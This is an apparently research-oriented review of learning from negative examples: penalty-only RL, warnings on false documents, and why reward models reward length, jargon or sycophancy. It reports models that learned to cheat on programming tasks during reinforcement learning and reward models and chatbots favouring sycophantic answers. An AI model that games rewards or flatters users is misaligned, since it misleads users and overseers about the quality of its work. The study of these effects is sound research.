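### Training on wrong answers alone

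Zhu and colleagues tested how much a model can learn from penalties alone. They had Qwen2.5-Math-7B attempt 7,500 maths problems, eight times each, while a program checked the final answers. One copy trained only on its right answers, another only on its wrong ones, and a third on both, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. The table gives the percentage of test problems that each copy solved in a single attempt and the percentage it solved at least once in 256 attempts.

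| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Right answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Both (PPO) | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% |

With one attempt at each MATH problem, the model trained only on wrong answers did almost as well as the one trained on both right and wrong answers. Training only on wrong answers also preserved the variety of the model's answers, whereas the model trained only on right answers solved fewer problems than the original model when given 256 attempts at each problem. The AIME results are less certain because that test has only 30 problems, and the gap between 53.3% and 46.7% is two problems.

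The original model could already solve 96.9% of the MATH problems given enough attempts. Penalising wrong answers moves probability to other answers the model considers plausible, and these therefore nearly always included the right one. Zhu and colleagues report that penalties alone also worked for Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. After hundreds of gradient steps, however, training on wrong answers alone began to worsen performance. Adding right answers at a tenth of the normal weight avoided this.

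In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on tasks that were much harder for the models. For the logic tests, they trained the models on a separate set of easy puzzles.

| Model and test | Before training | Both | Wrong answers only | Right answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, maths (MATH500) | 40.8% | 71.0% | 68.7% | 70.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths (MATH500) | 32.5% | 38.6% | 36.9% | 35.7% |
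| Qwen2.5 7B, logic (KOR-Bench) | 8.0% | 46.4% | 6.8% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, logic (SynLogic) | 0.8% | 21.0% | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mixed reasoning (BBH) | 38.6% | 49.1% | 34.2% | 43.3% |

On the logic puzzles, training on wrong answers achieved nothing, while training on right answers still helped a lot. To see why, suppose a puzzle has a million possible answers and the model gives each the same probability. Ruling out a thousand wrong ones raises the chance of the right one from 1 in 1,000,000 to only 1 in 999,000, whereas learning the right answer raises it to 1. Real networks generalise from one answer to similar ones, so they could learn more than this from wrong answers, but they still need some tendency towards the right answer.

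Wu and colleagues conclude that penalties alone work only where the model is already competent. The table suggests that the model doesn't need to be very competent, since they class Llama as weak at maths and it still got 4.4 of a possible 6.1 points from wrong answers alone. Llama's score fell on BBH, even though it was fairly competent there. The outcome may depend on how often the model solves the training problems, because early in puzzle training the models sometimes got every question in a batch wrong.

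Another possible explanation is that Qwen's training data included the maths test. Given the first 80% of each MATH500 question, Qwen reproduced the rest exactly in 40% of cases. But training on wrong answers also raised Llama's score from 60.4% to 67.2% on puzzles about unfamiliar operations, and Wu and colleagues found no sign that these puzzles had leaked.

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that even a version of Qwen already trained to reason got worse when it learned from only right or only wrong answers, and improved steadily only with both. Another model, Qwen3-8B-Base, made no steady progress on wrong answers alone and eventually produced garbled text. Tang and colleagues explain that the penalties kept moving probability from likely words to others, some of them irrelevant. When trained on right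 answers alone, the same model learned to guess without reasoning, and its score dropped sharply before recovering.

The effect of penalising wrong answers also depends on which ones are chosen. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that models learn much more from near misses than from random wrong answers. Near misses also have the most in common with right answers, which makes them risky to penalise. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) shows mathematically that penalising a wrong answer can make a right one less likely if the model represents the two similarly.

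All of these experiments use tasks with answers that a program can check. When the score comes from a reward model, a penalty may not mean that the answer is bad. Zhu and colleagues point out that developers often subtract the average score of a batch, so the same answer can get a reward in a weak batch and a penalty in a strong one. A chatbot could therefore learn to use more jargon from a poor answer that scored higher than the others in its batch.

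### Are prohibitions easier to learn than preferences?

In *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, Cheng (2026) draws the much broader conclusion from results like these that developers should concentrate on teaching models what people reject, because preferences are too complicated to specify. In Cheng's view, which of two answers is better depends on who is asking, what they already know and many qualities that affect one another. A prohibition, such as a ban on inventing citations, either applies or doesn't, and it stays the same in every context, so anyone can check it separately from the others. Cheng also expects each new prohibition to rule out more answers, until nearly everything left is acceptable.

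The claim about checking has some support. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) studied checks that can detect failure but can't confirm success. A program that fails a public test for a coding problem is always wrong, but programs that passed all the public tests were still wrong 20% to 67% of the time, depending on the benchmark and model. A developer can therefore trust a failed check more than a passed one.

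A check whose rejections are usually correct can still miss most errors. When Xu and colleagues had models look for mistakes in their own answers to olympiad maths problems, 96–97% of the rejected answers were wrong, but the models caught only 9–13% of all wrong answers. A model trained on those rejections would learn little about the mistakes they missed.

Xu and colleagues also designed a training method that uses only rejected answers. The penalty is larger when more of the model's other attempts at the same problem pass the checks. There is no penalty if every attempt fails, because the model then has no better answer to shift towards. On CodeContests, a set of programming problems, the method helped Qwen3-4B much more over many attempts than on the first. The share of problems solved within 512 attempts rose from 51.1% to 67.0%, while first-attempt success rose only from 25.0% to 26.9%.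 A standard method that also rewards passing answers reached 37.2% on the first attempt.

Cheng's other premises are harder to defend. Whether an answer wrongly reveals private information depends on who is asking, because patients have a right to see their own medical records and strangers usually don't. Eliminating prohibited answers may also leave nothing useful. "I can't help with that" contains no malware, invented citations or private data, so it satisfies prohibitions on all three. Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may need positive examples, and limits the proposal to properties such as safety, factual accuracy and consistency.

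Cheng's argument also compares specific prohibitions with vague preferences. Checking that an answer cites no sources is as easy as checking that it cites some, and "worse overall" is as hard to define as "better overall". Cheng's prohibitions seem easy to learn mainly because they are specific, not because they are negative. Cheng's example of Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with written principles, doesn't separate the effect of being specific from the effect of being negative, because it replaces human judgements of overall quality with an AI's judgements on specific rules. A fair test would compare specific prohibitions with equally specific requirements.

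### Recognising text in order to avoid it

A model has to recognise a particular piece of text to avoid it. Whatever it stores to recognise the text might also help it produce that text in another situation. In *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, Roger (2023) tested experimentally whether this can happen.

Roger first trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, to write random passwords of 16 tokens, with 26 possibilities for each token. Roger then used DPO to make 2,560 particular passwords extremely unlikely after the word "regular". Finally, Roger trained the model to produce 95% of those passwords after the word "reverse", while continuing to penalise all of them after "regular". The model had seen the remaining 5% only as text to avoid.

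After "reverse", the model still gave the tokens of those remaining passwords about 13% more probability than chance, or roughly 4.3% each instead of 3.8%. The effect was statistically significant across eight runs. The figure comes from the most favourable point in the last phase, which could have inflated it, but random passwords measured the same way scored slightly below chance.

The effect required a rather artificial setup. It disappeared without the two prefixes, or when Roger didn't freeze the second half of the network while the model memorised the penalised passwords. It occurred only in some models, and only when Roger held back fewer than a quarter of the passwords from the last phase. The experiment shows that a model can reuse text it has seen only as a penalised example, but gives little reason to expect this in ordinary training.

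The underlying problem could still affect reward models. A reward model that penalises jargon has to detect it first, just as the skin-lesion classifier had to detect patches. If later training reversed the sign of one weight after the detector, the model would reward jargon instead.

### Documents marked as false

A written warning is part of the context a language model trains on and, unlike a penalty, doesn't reverse the direction of the gradient. The model's loss falls if it predicts each word in a document well, including the words after "The following claim is false". It can therefore lower its loss by learning the claim and the warning together, without treating the claim as false anywhere else.

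*Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) tested this with insecure computer code. A model trained on insecure code with warnings such as "DO NOT USE" wrote insecure code in 76.7% of its outputs, compared with 83.3% for training without warnings. The difference wasn't statistically significant. Every output from the model trained with warnings contained a warning, so it hadn't simply ignored them. It had learned that insecure code follows a warning, as it did in the training data.

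An informal experiment in 2026 produced a similar result with Qwen3-30B-A3B. The researcher trained some copies on documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, and others on versions of them that began and ended with a warning that the content was false. When asked about cheating, both groups mentioned the methods much more often than the original model did. In later reinforcement learning, both also cheated more than a copy that hadn't been trained on the documents, although mostly by a simpler method than the ones the documents described.

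That experiment used only two random seeds per group, and the results varied a good deal between them. The documents weren't mixed with ordinary text, which might have weakened the effect of the warnings. The experiment also measured whether the models knew about the methods, which is different from believing a false statement, since a person can read that a trick doesn't work and still be able to describe it.

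In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers trained models on invented documents that each began with a disclaimer saying the document was false. The disclaimers made the models less likely to believe outlandish claims but had little or no effect on plausible ones. This may be because the models' existing knowledge supports the disclaimer when a claim is absurd but is less likely to contradict a plausible claim. The researchers did prevent the false beliefs when they also trained the models explicitly to pretend that the documents were true.

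Models can learn from labels if earlier training has shown that the labels matter. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), a model first saw definitions with one of two tags, only one of which marked a reliable source. When later trained on new definitions, it absorbed those with the reliable tag much more than the others. Ordinary next-word training was enough to produce this difference.

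Training on corrected falsehoods also seems to help. In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) trained models on truthful text and on false claims paired with corrections. The pairs made up 5–10% of the training tokens. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose by 12 percentage points, and the rate at which the models rejected misinformation rose by 30 points. Each correction also supplied a true statement, so these gains don't show that a warning alone would have worked.

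A reward model's rejected responses carry less of this risk, because the Bradley–Terry loss lowers their scores relative to the chosen responses. But the model's pretraining text includes plenty of advice that quotes the phrases it warns against, so some of the associations the model brings to preference training could come from text meant to discourage those phrases.

### When avoidance prevents correction

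A system that rejects an option without trying it gets no feedback, so it can't discover that the option was good. Eiser, Fazio and colleagues (2003) studied this in *Connectionist Simulation of Attitude Learning*, using a small neural network that had to decide which beans to eat in a virtual world. Good beans supplied energy and bad ones used it up. The beans differed in shape and number of speckles, and beans that looked alike were usually similar in quality.

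The network gave each bean a score between 0 and 1 and ate it if the score was at least 0.5. With full feedback it learned from every bean, and with contingent feedback only from the beans it ate. Eiser and colleagues then built a second network that chose partly at random, so it sometimes ate beans with low scores. They also tried making this network take more risks even when it had plenty of energy. There were 18 beans of each kind, and the table shows the average number that the networks classified correctly after training.

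| Feedback and choice | Good beans correct | Bad beans correct |
|---|---|---|
| Full feedback | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Contingent feedback | 12.6 | 17.5 |
| Contingent, some random choices | 12.6 | 18.0 |
| Contingent, more risk-taking | 18.0 | 18.0 |

With contingent feedback, the first network wrongly rejected 30% of the good beans. When it classified a bad bean as good, it ate the bean and the feedback corrected the mistake, but when it classified a good bean as bad, it left the bean alone and got no feedback, so the mistake remained. It also gave beans it had never seen a lower average score, 0.42 compared with 0.53 under full feedback. People who played a similar game were also much less accurate on good beans than on bad ones.

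A few random choices didn't solve the problem. The lower a bean's score fell, the less often the network tried it, and what the network had learned about similar beans could outweigh a single good experience. Greater risk-taking removed the asymmetry completely, but the researchers had to discard nine runs in which the risk-taking network ran out of energy early in training. The more cautious versions with the same feedback had no such failures.

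This network learned what was bad without trouble, but when it misjudged a good bean as bad, it stopped collecting the evidence that would have corrected the mistake. With full feedback, the same network learned both kinds of bean perfectly, so the asymmetry came from the way it gathered data.

Training a reward model on fixed pairs is closer to full feedback, because the loss depends on the scores of both responses, however low. The problem can return when developers collect new pairs from a chatbot already trained on the reward model's scores. If the reward model wrongly gave plain answers low scores, the chatbot may have stopped writing them, and annotators can't choose an answer they never see. Showing annotators some answers that the reward model scores badly would restore the missing feedback, although they would spend part of their time on answers that really are bad.

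## How reward models come to reward what people dislike

A reward model can give longer answers higher scores even when the annotators whose choices it was trained on marked answers down for being long. This can happen without anyone making a mistake, if good answers tend to be long and the model measures length better than it measures quality.

### How a real penalty disappears

Let c be the quality of an answer's content and l its length, each scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of 1. Suppose their correlation is 0.6 and people's true reward is

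true reward = c − 0.4·l

Each extra unit of length lowers the reward by 0.4 if the content stays the same. But answers that are one unit longer also have content that is better by 0.6 on average. A model that can measure only length therefore predicts the reward best by giving length a weight of 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2. If length and content quality are normally distributed, the longer of two random answers is better about 58% of the time, so annotators appear to slightly prefer longer answers.

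Most reward models can measure quality to some extent. If the model's measurement of c contains a random error with variance v, the best weight for length is

−0.4 + 0.6·v / (v + 0.64)

The first term is the true penalty. The second is the credit the model gives to length because length predicts the part of quality the model can't measure. The 0.64 is the variance in quality that length doesn't predict, or 1 − 0.6².

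| Error variance in measuring quality | Weight on measured quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect measurement) | 1.00 | −0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.72 | −0.23 |
| 1 | 0.39 | −0.03 |
| 1.28 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.14 | +0.12 |
| No measurement of quality | – | +0.20 |

When the error is as large as the variation in quality, less than a tenth of the penalty remains. Collecting more pairs of the same kind doesn't help, because these are the weights a model reaches with unlimited data. The Bradley–Terry loss leads to the same signs, since with normally distributed features it multiplies both weights by the same positive number. Random labelling errors also shrink both weights together, so they can't turn a penalty into a reward. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) lists factors that may lead a model to learn the wrong reward, including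 noisy preferences, distractor features and causes the model can only partly observe.

A positive weight on length predicts people's choices reasonably well when longer answers tend to be better. It fails when someone pads an answer without improving it. A chatbot trained on the length-only model's scores can gain 0.2 points for each unit of padding while the true reward falls by 0.4.

The same arithmetic can hide a positive association. If people liked length but long answers tended to be worse, a true weight of +0.4 and a correlation of −0.6 between length and quality would give the length-only model a weight of −0.2. Inverse relationships are probably hidden more often, because thorough, expert answers tend to be long and technical. That pattern would come from what people write, so even a network with no bias toward either sign would learn it.

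A reward model can also fail to learn a penalty because the responses in each training pair don't differ in the penalized feature. As in the earlier example with a single weight, the model learns nothing about jargon from a pair whose responses contain equally many technical terms, even if the annotator hated both. A developer who collects a million pairs from a chatbot that always writes long answers will learn a lot about which long answers people prefer, but almost nothing about whether they would have preferred short ones.

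### Five features in rewritten pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues found the jargon result in a study of five features: length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user). They used 100 questions for each feature. The questions for length, lists and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. For sycophancy, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" The vagueness questions were about research on language technology.

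For each counterfactual pair, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The pair consists of these two rewrites because a difference in reward between the original answer and the first rewrite might come from other changes GPT-4o made rather than from the feature.

Four reward models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters scored the pairs. All four were trained on Skywork, a public collection of about 80,000 preference pairs. Three people also judged each pair, and the majority's choice counted as the human preference. Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The presence of a feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model.

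These averages combine very different results:

| Feature added | Reward models chose it | People chose it | Link with preference in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| List structure | 89.5% | about as often | positive |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often | similar to people's choices in the test |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | similar to people's choices in the test |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | positive |
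| Sycophancy | a little less often than people | about 50% | similar to people's choices in the test |

For length and vagueness, the models favoured the version that people tended to reject. For jargon, they were close to indifferent, much like the row of the worked example where the weight on length is −0.03 and the penalty has almost gone but hasn't become a reward. Lists are hardly a case of rewarding what people dislike, since people liked them too, and the models disagreed with the majority in only 12.6% of those pairs.

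Disagreement on individual pairs is a less reliable measure than these overall rates. Bharadwaj and colleagues score agreement among the three judges as 1 if they were unanimous and 2/3 if they split two to one. Three people flipping coins would average 75% on this scale. The judges averaged 71.9% on length and 74.1% on sycophancy, with ties and three-way splits excluded. Chance therefore largely determined which version won a particular pair, and even an excellent reward model would often have disagreed with the majority. The 40.6% disagreement on sycophancy is therefore not very informative. The finding that people chose the longer version in only 33.7% of pairs is more reliable, because it averages over about 90 pairs and has a margin of error of about ten points.

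Agreement was highest on vagueness, at 85.7%, but the three judges for those questions were the paper's own authors, because the questions needed specialist knowledge. They knew what the study was about and could probably tell which answer was meant to be vague.

The researchers also asked three general-purpose chatbots, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to choose between the versions. The chatbots chose the sycophantic answer in roughly 75–85% of pairs, far more often than people or the reward models did.

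### Was there an inverse relationship to learn?

In the raw training data, lists and jargon were positively associated with annotators' choices, so the reward models had no visible inverse relationship to learn. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one response in a training pair was a list, annotators had chosen the list 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was the 54.4% reported earlier. The table's results for these two features therefore don't show that reward models can't learn that less of something is better.

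As with length in the worked example, people may dislike jargon even if the jargon figure doesn't show it, and they did reject jargon when the rewritten pairs isolated it. But a model can't learn a hidden dislike or liking unless it can measure the expertise that comes with the jargon.

Length is the most likely case of a real failure by the reward models. The correlation between length and people's choices was about the same in the training sample as in the test, where people clearly preferred the shorter version. The training data therefore seem to have leaned slightly against length, but the reward models still favoured it.

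A raw correlation can also make a feature that people like look like one they dislike. Suppose that people slightly like detail, so that the true reward is c + 0.2·l, where c is quality and l is length, but that many of the long answers in the data are wrong, giving quality and length a correlation of −0.4. A model that uses only length would learn a weight of 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2. A model that can also recognise wrong answers would correctly learn +0.2. It would prefer the longer of two equally good answers, even though longer answers lost more often in its training data.

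The rewritten pairs may also differ in more than length. In the paper's example, the short version describes exercise as improving heart health, strengthening muscles and reducing stress. The long version adds a recommended 30 minutes a day and an effect on cortisol levels, so it also contains more information and jargon. A model that chose it might have been rewarding the details rather than the length.

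Many other reward models have learned from data in which length and preference are positively related. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that longer responses are over-represented among the chosen ones in preference datasets. It also cites work by Mahmoud and colleagues on training chatbots with checklists, where criteria that required something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight. Meeting these criteria correlated with the length of the answer, while meeting criteria that required something to be absent did not. A checklist that mostly lists things to include can therefore reward length even if none of its criteria mention it.

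Changing the training data can reverse a reward model's bias. The developers of several newer reward models chose training data to remove the preference for long answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found in *One Bias After Another* that these models now penalise verbosity.

**Vagueness** is harder to interpret because the rewriting changed several things at once. GPT-4o was instructed to touch briefly on a wider range of topics in the vague version and to go deeper into the most relevant one in the specific version, so the models may have rewarded breadth. The paper's published example of a vague answer is also a series of labelled points, much like the list structure that both people and models preferred. Besides, "less vague is better" and "more specific is better" describe the same judgement. A model that gets it wrong has failed to learn a positive association as well as an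 inverse one, so the result can't show that inverse relationships are harder to learn.

In this test, people chose the more agreeable answer about half the time, so their choices gave the models no dislike of **sycophancy** to learn. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* found that, in Anthropic's helpfulness data, whether an answer matched the user's beliefs and biases strongly predicted whether people preferred it. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on which answers people choose, so a reward model that favours flattery may have fitted those choices correctly, even though many people would say they don't want a chatbot to flatter them.

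### What a thousand extra pairs changed

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to teach the reward models the missing penalties. They found training pairs in which neither response had a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and kept the original choice. The feature therefore appears only in the rejected response of each new pair, so each gradient step lowers the feature's weight. They continued training each reward model on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature, about 1% of the size of the original collection. For lists and jargon, they mixed in 250 additional examples from Chatbot Arena to keep the models from overfitting to the artificial pairs.

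The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Feature | Change in how often models chose it | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| List structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to +0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |
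| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to +6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often models and people chose a feature fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed.

After the extra training, the models chose versions with each feature less often, but this brought their choices closer to people's only for features people disliked. People chose the longer version in 33.7% of pairs. If a model switches to the shorter version in a random pair, it fixes a disagreement with probability 0.663 and creates one with probability 0.337, so each switch removes about a third of a disagreement on average. A shift of 15.2 points should therefore reduce disagreement by about 5 points, close to the 3.4 observed. For jargon, the same calculation predicts a reduction of 15 points, and the observed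 reduction was 17.

For lists, the calculation predicts an increase of about 8 points, because people chose the list roughly nine times in ten. The observed increase was 4.7 points, from 12.6% to 17.3%. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe this as overcorrecting biases that were already conservative. The increases for lists and sycophancy are well within the margin of error, but we should expect an increase for lists, because the new pairs teach the model to reject something people like. Those pairs contain no new human judgements about the feature, so the model can't learn from them how much to penalise it.

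The new pairs also don't isolate the feature, since annotators had already rejected the response for other reasons. This makes the training signal rather weak, because the Bradley–Terry loss updates the model in proportion to the probability it gives to the wrong order. If the model already scores the chosen response 2 points higher, that probability is 0.12, compared with 0.5 when the scores are equal. Two versions of the same response, with and without the feature, would give a signal about four times as strong, but the researchers would first have had to check that people preferred the version without it.

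Even this weak training taught the models to penalize length, jargon and vagueness at once. The researchers pooled 500 pairs for each and trained the models on all 1,500. The models then chose the longer version in 45.2% of pairs, down from 60.1%, the version with jargon in just over 23%, down from 47.5%, and the vague version in 38.5%, down from about 61%. Their RewardBench score fell by about 0.9%.

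This is strong evidence that reward models can learn inverse relationships, but weaker evidence that they learned the right ones. GPT-4o added the features to both the training and test pairs, following the same instructions, so the models may have partly learned to recognise how GPT-4o writes jargon. Testing them on jargon written by people would show how far the penalty extends.

### Signs inside reward models

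A model that doesn't penalise verbosity might be unable to detect it. This is fairly easy to check in ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 separately labelled outputs, such as helpfulness, safety and verbosity. An informal analysis used 200 pairs of answers that human raters had scored very differently for verbosity but similarly for everything else. ArmoRM's verbosity output was higher for the more verbose answer in 95% of the pairs.

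On 800 pairs from Anthropic's preference data, the same verbosity output was higher for the chosen response in only 39%. The analysis counts this as a failure to predict human judgement, but a good verbosity detector should score below 50% on any data in which people prefer the less verbose answer. Whether verbosity raises or lowers the final reward depends on the sign with which the model uses the detector.

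ArmoRM's outputs are also substantially correlated with each other. Across 1,600 responses, the correlation was 0.77 between verbosity and complexity, and 0.94 between helpfulness and correctness. The weights of the different outputs point in nearly independent directions, and the overlap between those directions explained only 28% of the variation in these correlations. Most of the variation probably comes from the internal state that all the outputs share. Penalizing the verbosity output would therefore tend to penalize complex answers too, including those whose complexity people wanted.

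Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Preference Representations*, looked for such features by training probes on the final internal states of a range of reward models. Most of the models scored between 78% and 82% at telling verbose answers from succinct ones. These scores may not show that the models detect verbosity, because three models scored exactly 82.2% on this task, and five scored exactly 90.9% on complexity. Probes would produce identical scores like these if they gave the more common label every time. ArmoRM's targeted pairs are therefore better evidence that a reward model can detect verbosity.

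Sparse autoencoders show more directly which features raise a reward model's score and which lower it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once, so that each tends to correspond to a recognisable concept. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model by inserting one halfway through a Llama 3 network and removing the later layers. The score is the sum of the features' activities, each multiplied by a weight. A negative weight is the simplest form of inverse relationship, because the score falls when the feature is active.

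They trained this model on the same Skywork collection as Bharadwaj and colleagues' four models. A feature for harmful advice had a weight of −0.00088, and one for offensive language had a weight of −0.00083. These penalties were about as large as the rewards for two of the positive features, calculations and programming (+0.00080) and ethical considerations (+0.00071). The largest version of the model, with about 4 billion parameters, scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, slightly above the 71.8 of an ordinary Skywork reward model about twice its size. The unusual design therefore doesn't seem to have made it perform poorly.

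These four features are showcase examples, and a feature's effect on the score depends on both its weight and how active it is. The labels are also approximate. GPT-4o wrote them after reading text that activated each feature, and one of the snippets for "derogatory and offensive" is a mild joke about nationalities in a bar. Still, the example shows that preference training on this collection can produce clear penalties. Unlike jargon, harmful advice seldom comes with qualities people want, so there is little reward to offset its penalty.

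*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* describes a similar search in an older reward model with about 7 billion parameters, trained on Anthropic's preference data. The author removed features one at a time and measured the change in score, which tests whether the model uses the features it contains. Features for repeated text, web addresses and the phrase "I don't know" all lowered the score. Removing the "I don't know" feature raised one response's score from 4.79 to 6.02. The penalty on web addresses was so strong that an answer containing a made-up address scored below an irrelevant fact about Paris.

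A reader of that work counted how often these strings appear in the training data. "https://" appeared only in the chosen response in 199 pairs and only in the rejected response in 940. For "I don't know", the counts were 165 and 230. The model had therefore learned two inverse relationships present in its data. It learned the one for web addresses from about 1,100 informative pairs out of roughly 160,000.

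The reward model seems to have learned its penalties for web addresses and for "I don't know" too crudely. People chose the response with a web address in 17% of the pairs where only one response had one, and an honest "I don't know" is sometimes the best answer. Removing the five strongest features for web addresses didn't close the gap in scores, so the model must have stored part of that penalty elsewhere. The search covered only the 2,000 pairs with the largest score differences, which would favour strong, simple features like these. Within those limits, the model made mistakes in both directions, penalising harmless links and giving higher scores to answers that added "Thank you. No problem!" or told the user "You're right".

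### Easily detected features

Length, links and stock phrases are much easier to detect than accuracy. In the worked example, the error variance v represents how hard quality is to detect, and a larger v moves credit from quality to length. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, tested how such differences affect GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

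In one of their tasks, the model continued film reviews. It earned reward for positive text if the prompt began with a rating above 6 out of 10, and for negative text otherwise. At first, the word "review" followed the rating whenever the rating was high and never when it was low, so the model could earn full reward by using either the rating (the true clue) or the word (the spurious one). The researchers measured how easily a probe could learn to detect each clue in the original model. Across their tasks, the trained model relied more on the true clue when it was easier to detect than the spurious one.

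They then added counterexamples in which the spurious clue appeared without the true one. The model needed more of them when the true clue was harder to detect. Counterexamples had to make up 1% of the training prompts when the true clue was the choice between "film" and "movie", 5% when it was the rating, and 50% when it was a count of spaces. At 50%, the model also overcorrected and began to write negative text even when both clues were present, as if the true clue never occurred.

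Cruz and colleagues trained a text generator with reinforcement learning and used one spurious clue at a time, so their percentages don't carry over to reward models. Their design follows earlier work by Lovering and colleagues, who found the same tendency in supervised fine-tuning, which is closer to how reward models learn. For jargon, the counterexamples would be pairs in which the technical answer is no more expert than the plain one and people chose the plain one. Bharadwaj and colleagues added 750 jargon pairs, equal to only about 1% of the original data, but they trained the models on these pairs three times at the end of training, with little other data mixed in.

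## Whether reward models and AI judges follow a reversed question

A user's request can reverse what counts as a good answer. "Cruelty" is a poor answer to a question about the greatest thing ever but a reasonable one to a question about the worst. Extra detail helps someone who wants a full explanation and annoys someone who wants one sentence. A reward model or AI judge therefore has to use the request to determine whether a feature should raise or lower an answer's score.

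### The greatest thing and the worst thing

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, tested whether reward models follow a reversed question by using single-token answers. They gave ten open reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored every token (a word or fragment of a word) in its vocabulary of roughly 128,000 or 256,000 tokens as an answer. The researchers repeated the test with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest".

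To see how the scores depended on meaning, they used a published list that rates words from −5 (very negative) to +5 (very positive). They fitted one line to the positive words and another to the negative words. The slope of each line is how much the reward changes with each point of sentiment.

| Question | Words with higher scores | Steeper slope, on average | Models with that pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
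| Greatest thing | Positive | Among positive words | 8 of 10 |
| Best thing | Positive | Among positive words | 9 of 10 |
| Worst thing | Negative | Among negative words | 5 of 10 |

Negative words scored higher when the question was about the worst thing, so the models generally followed the reversal. The slopes suggest that the models separate suitable answers more finely than unsuitable ones. That seems reasonable, because "bad" and "catastrophic" are both wrong answers to a question about the greatest thing. But a model that followed the reversal perfectly should separate negative words more finely than positive ones for "worst", and only half of the models did.

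One possible reason is that training against harmful content lowers the scores of violent words even where they fit the question. Another possible reason is that the models prefer common words. After controlling for sentiment, Christian and colleagues found that common words scored significantly higher in eight of the ten models for the "worst" question, but in only two for the "best" question. Positive words tend to be more common in English, so this preference would raise their scores even when the answer should be negative.

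Christian and colleagues also added each token's scores for "best" and "worst", which cancels whatever reverses between the two questions, and subtracted one from the other, which cancels whatever stays the same. Subtracting put words such as "happiness", "joy" and "love" at one end of the ranking and "war", "death" and "cancer" at the other, although one model put "pizza" at the top. However, subtraction would give the same ranking if "love" still scored higher than "war" as the worst thing ever, but by a smaller margin than for "best". The slopes are better evidence of a reversal because the researchers calculated them separately for each question.

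When the scores for the "best" and "worst" questions were added, "subjective", "depends" and "impossible" ranked near the top, and fragments of computer code ranked near the bottom. The paper concludes that the models don't treat "best" as simply the inverse of "worst". Models shouldn't treat them that way, because some responses, such as code fragments, are bad answers to both questions.

In all ten models, most tokens scored low and a few scored well above the rest. This is probably largely because the vocabulary is full of fragments that don't answer anything. A comparison with human rankings gives better evidence that the models rank bad things inaccurately. Visitors to the website EloEverything had compared about 7,500 people, things and ideas in pairs. Christian and colleagues measured how well the models reproduced the resulting order, using a scale on which 1 means the same order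 and 0 means no relationship. The average was 0.19 for the 100 items that people ranked highest and 0.08 for the 100 they ranked lowest. People ranked the Holocaust last, but most of the models ranked it substantially higher.

The paper suggests that annotation may contribute, because developers ask people which response is better and not which is worse. This wording could matter only if it changes which response people favor, since "A is better" and "B is worse" produce the same training pair for the Bradley–Terry loss. Christian and colleagues cite a study in which wording did change people's choices. People choosing between two holidays tended to pick the one with more good features, but when they had to cancel one, they tended to cancel that same holiday because it also had more bad features.

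Testing with one-word answers has clear limits. "Worst" is a common word with its own associations, so a model can handle it without being able to process "not the best". One-word answers also can't show how a model weighs an unwanted feature against the rest of a long answer, and they may be unusual inputs. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) reports that AI judges consistently gave low scores to bare answers such as "yes" and "no", although the questions in that test didn't ask for one-word answers.

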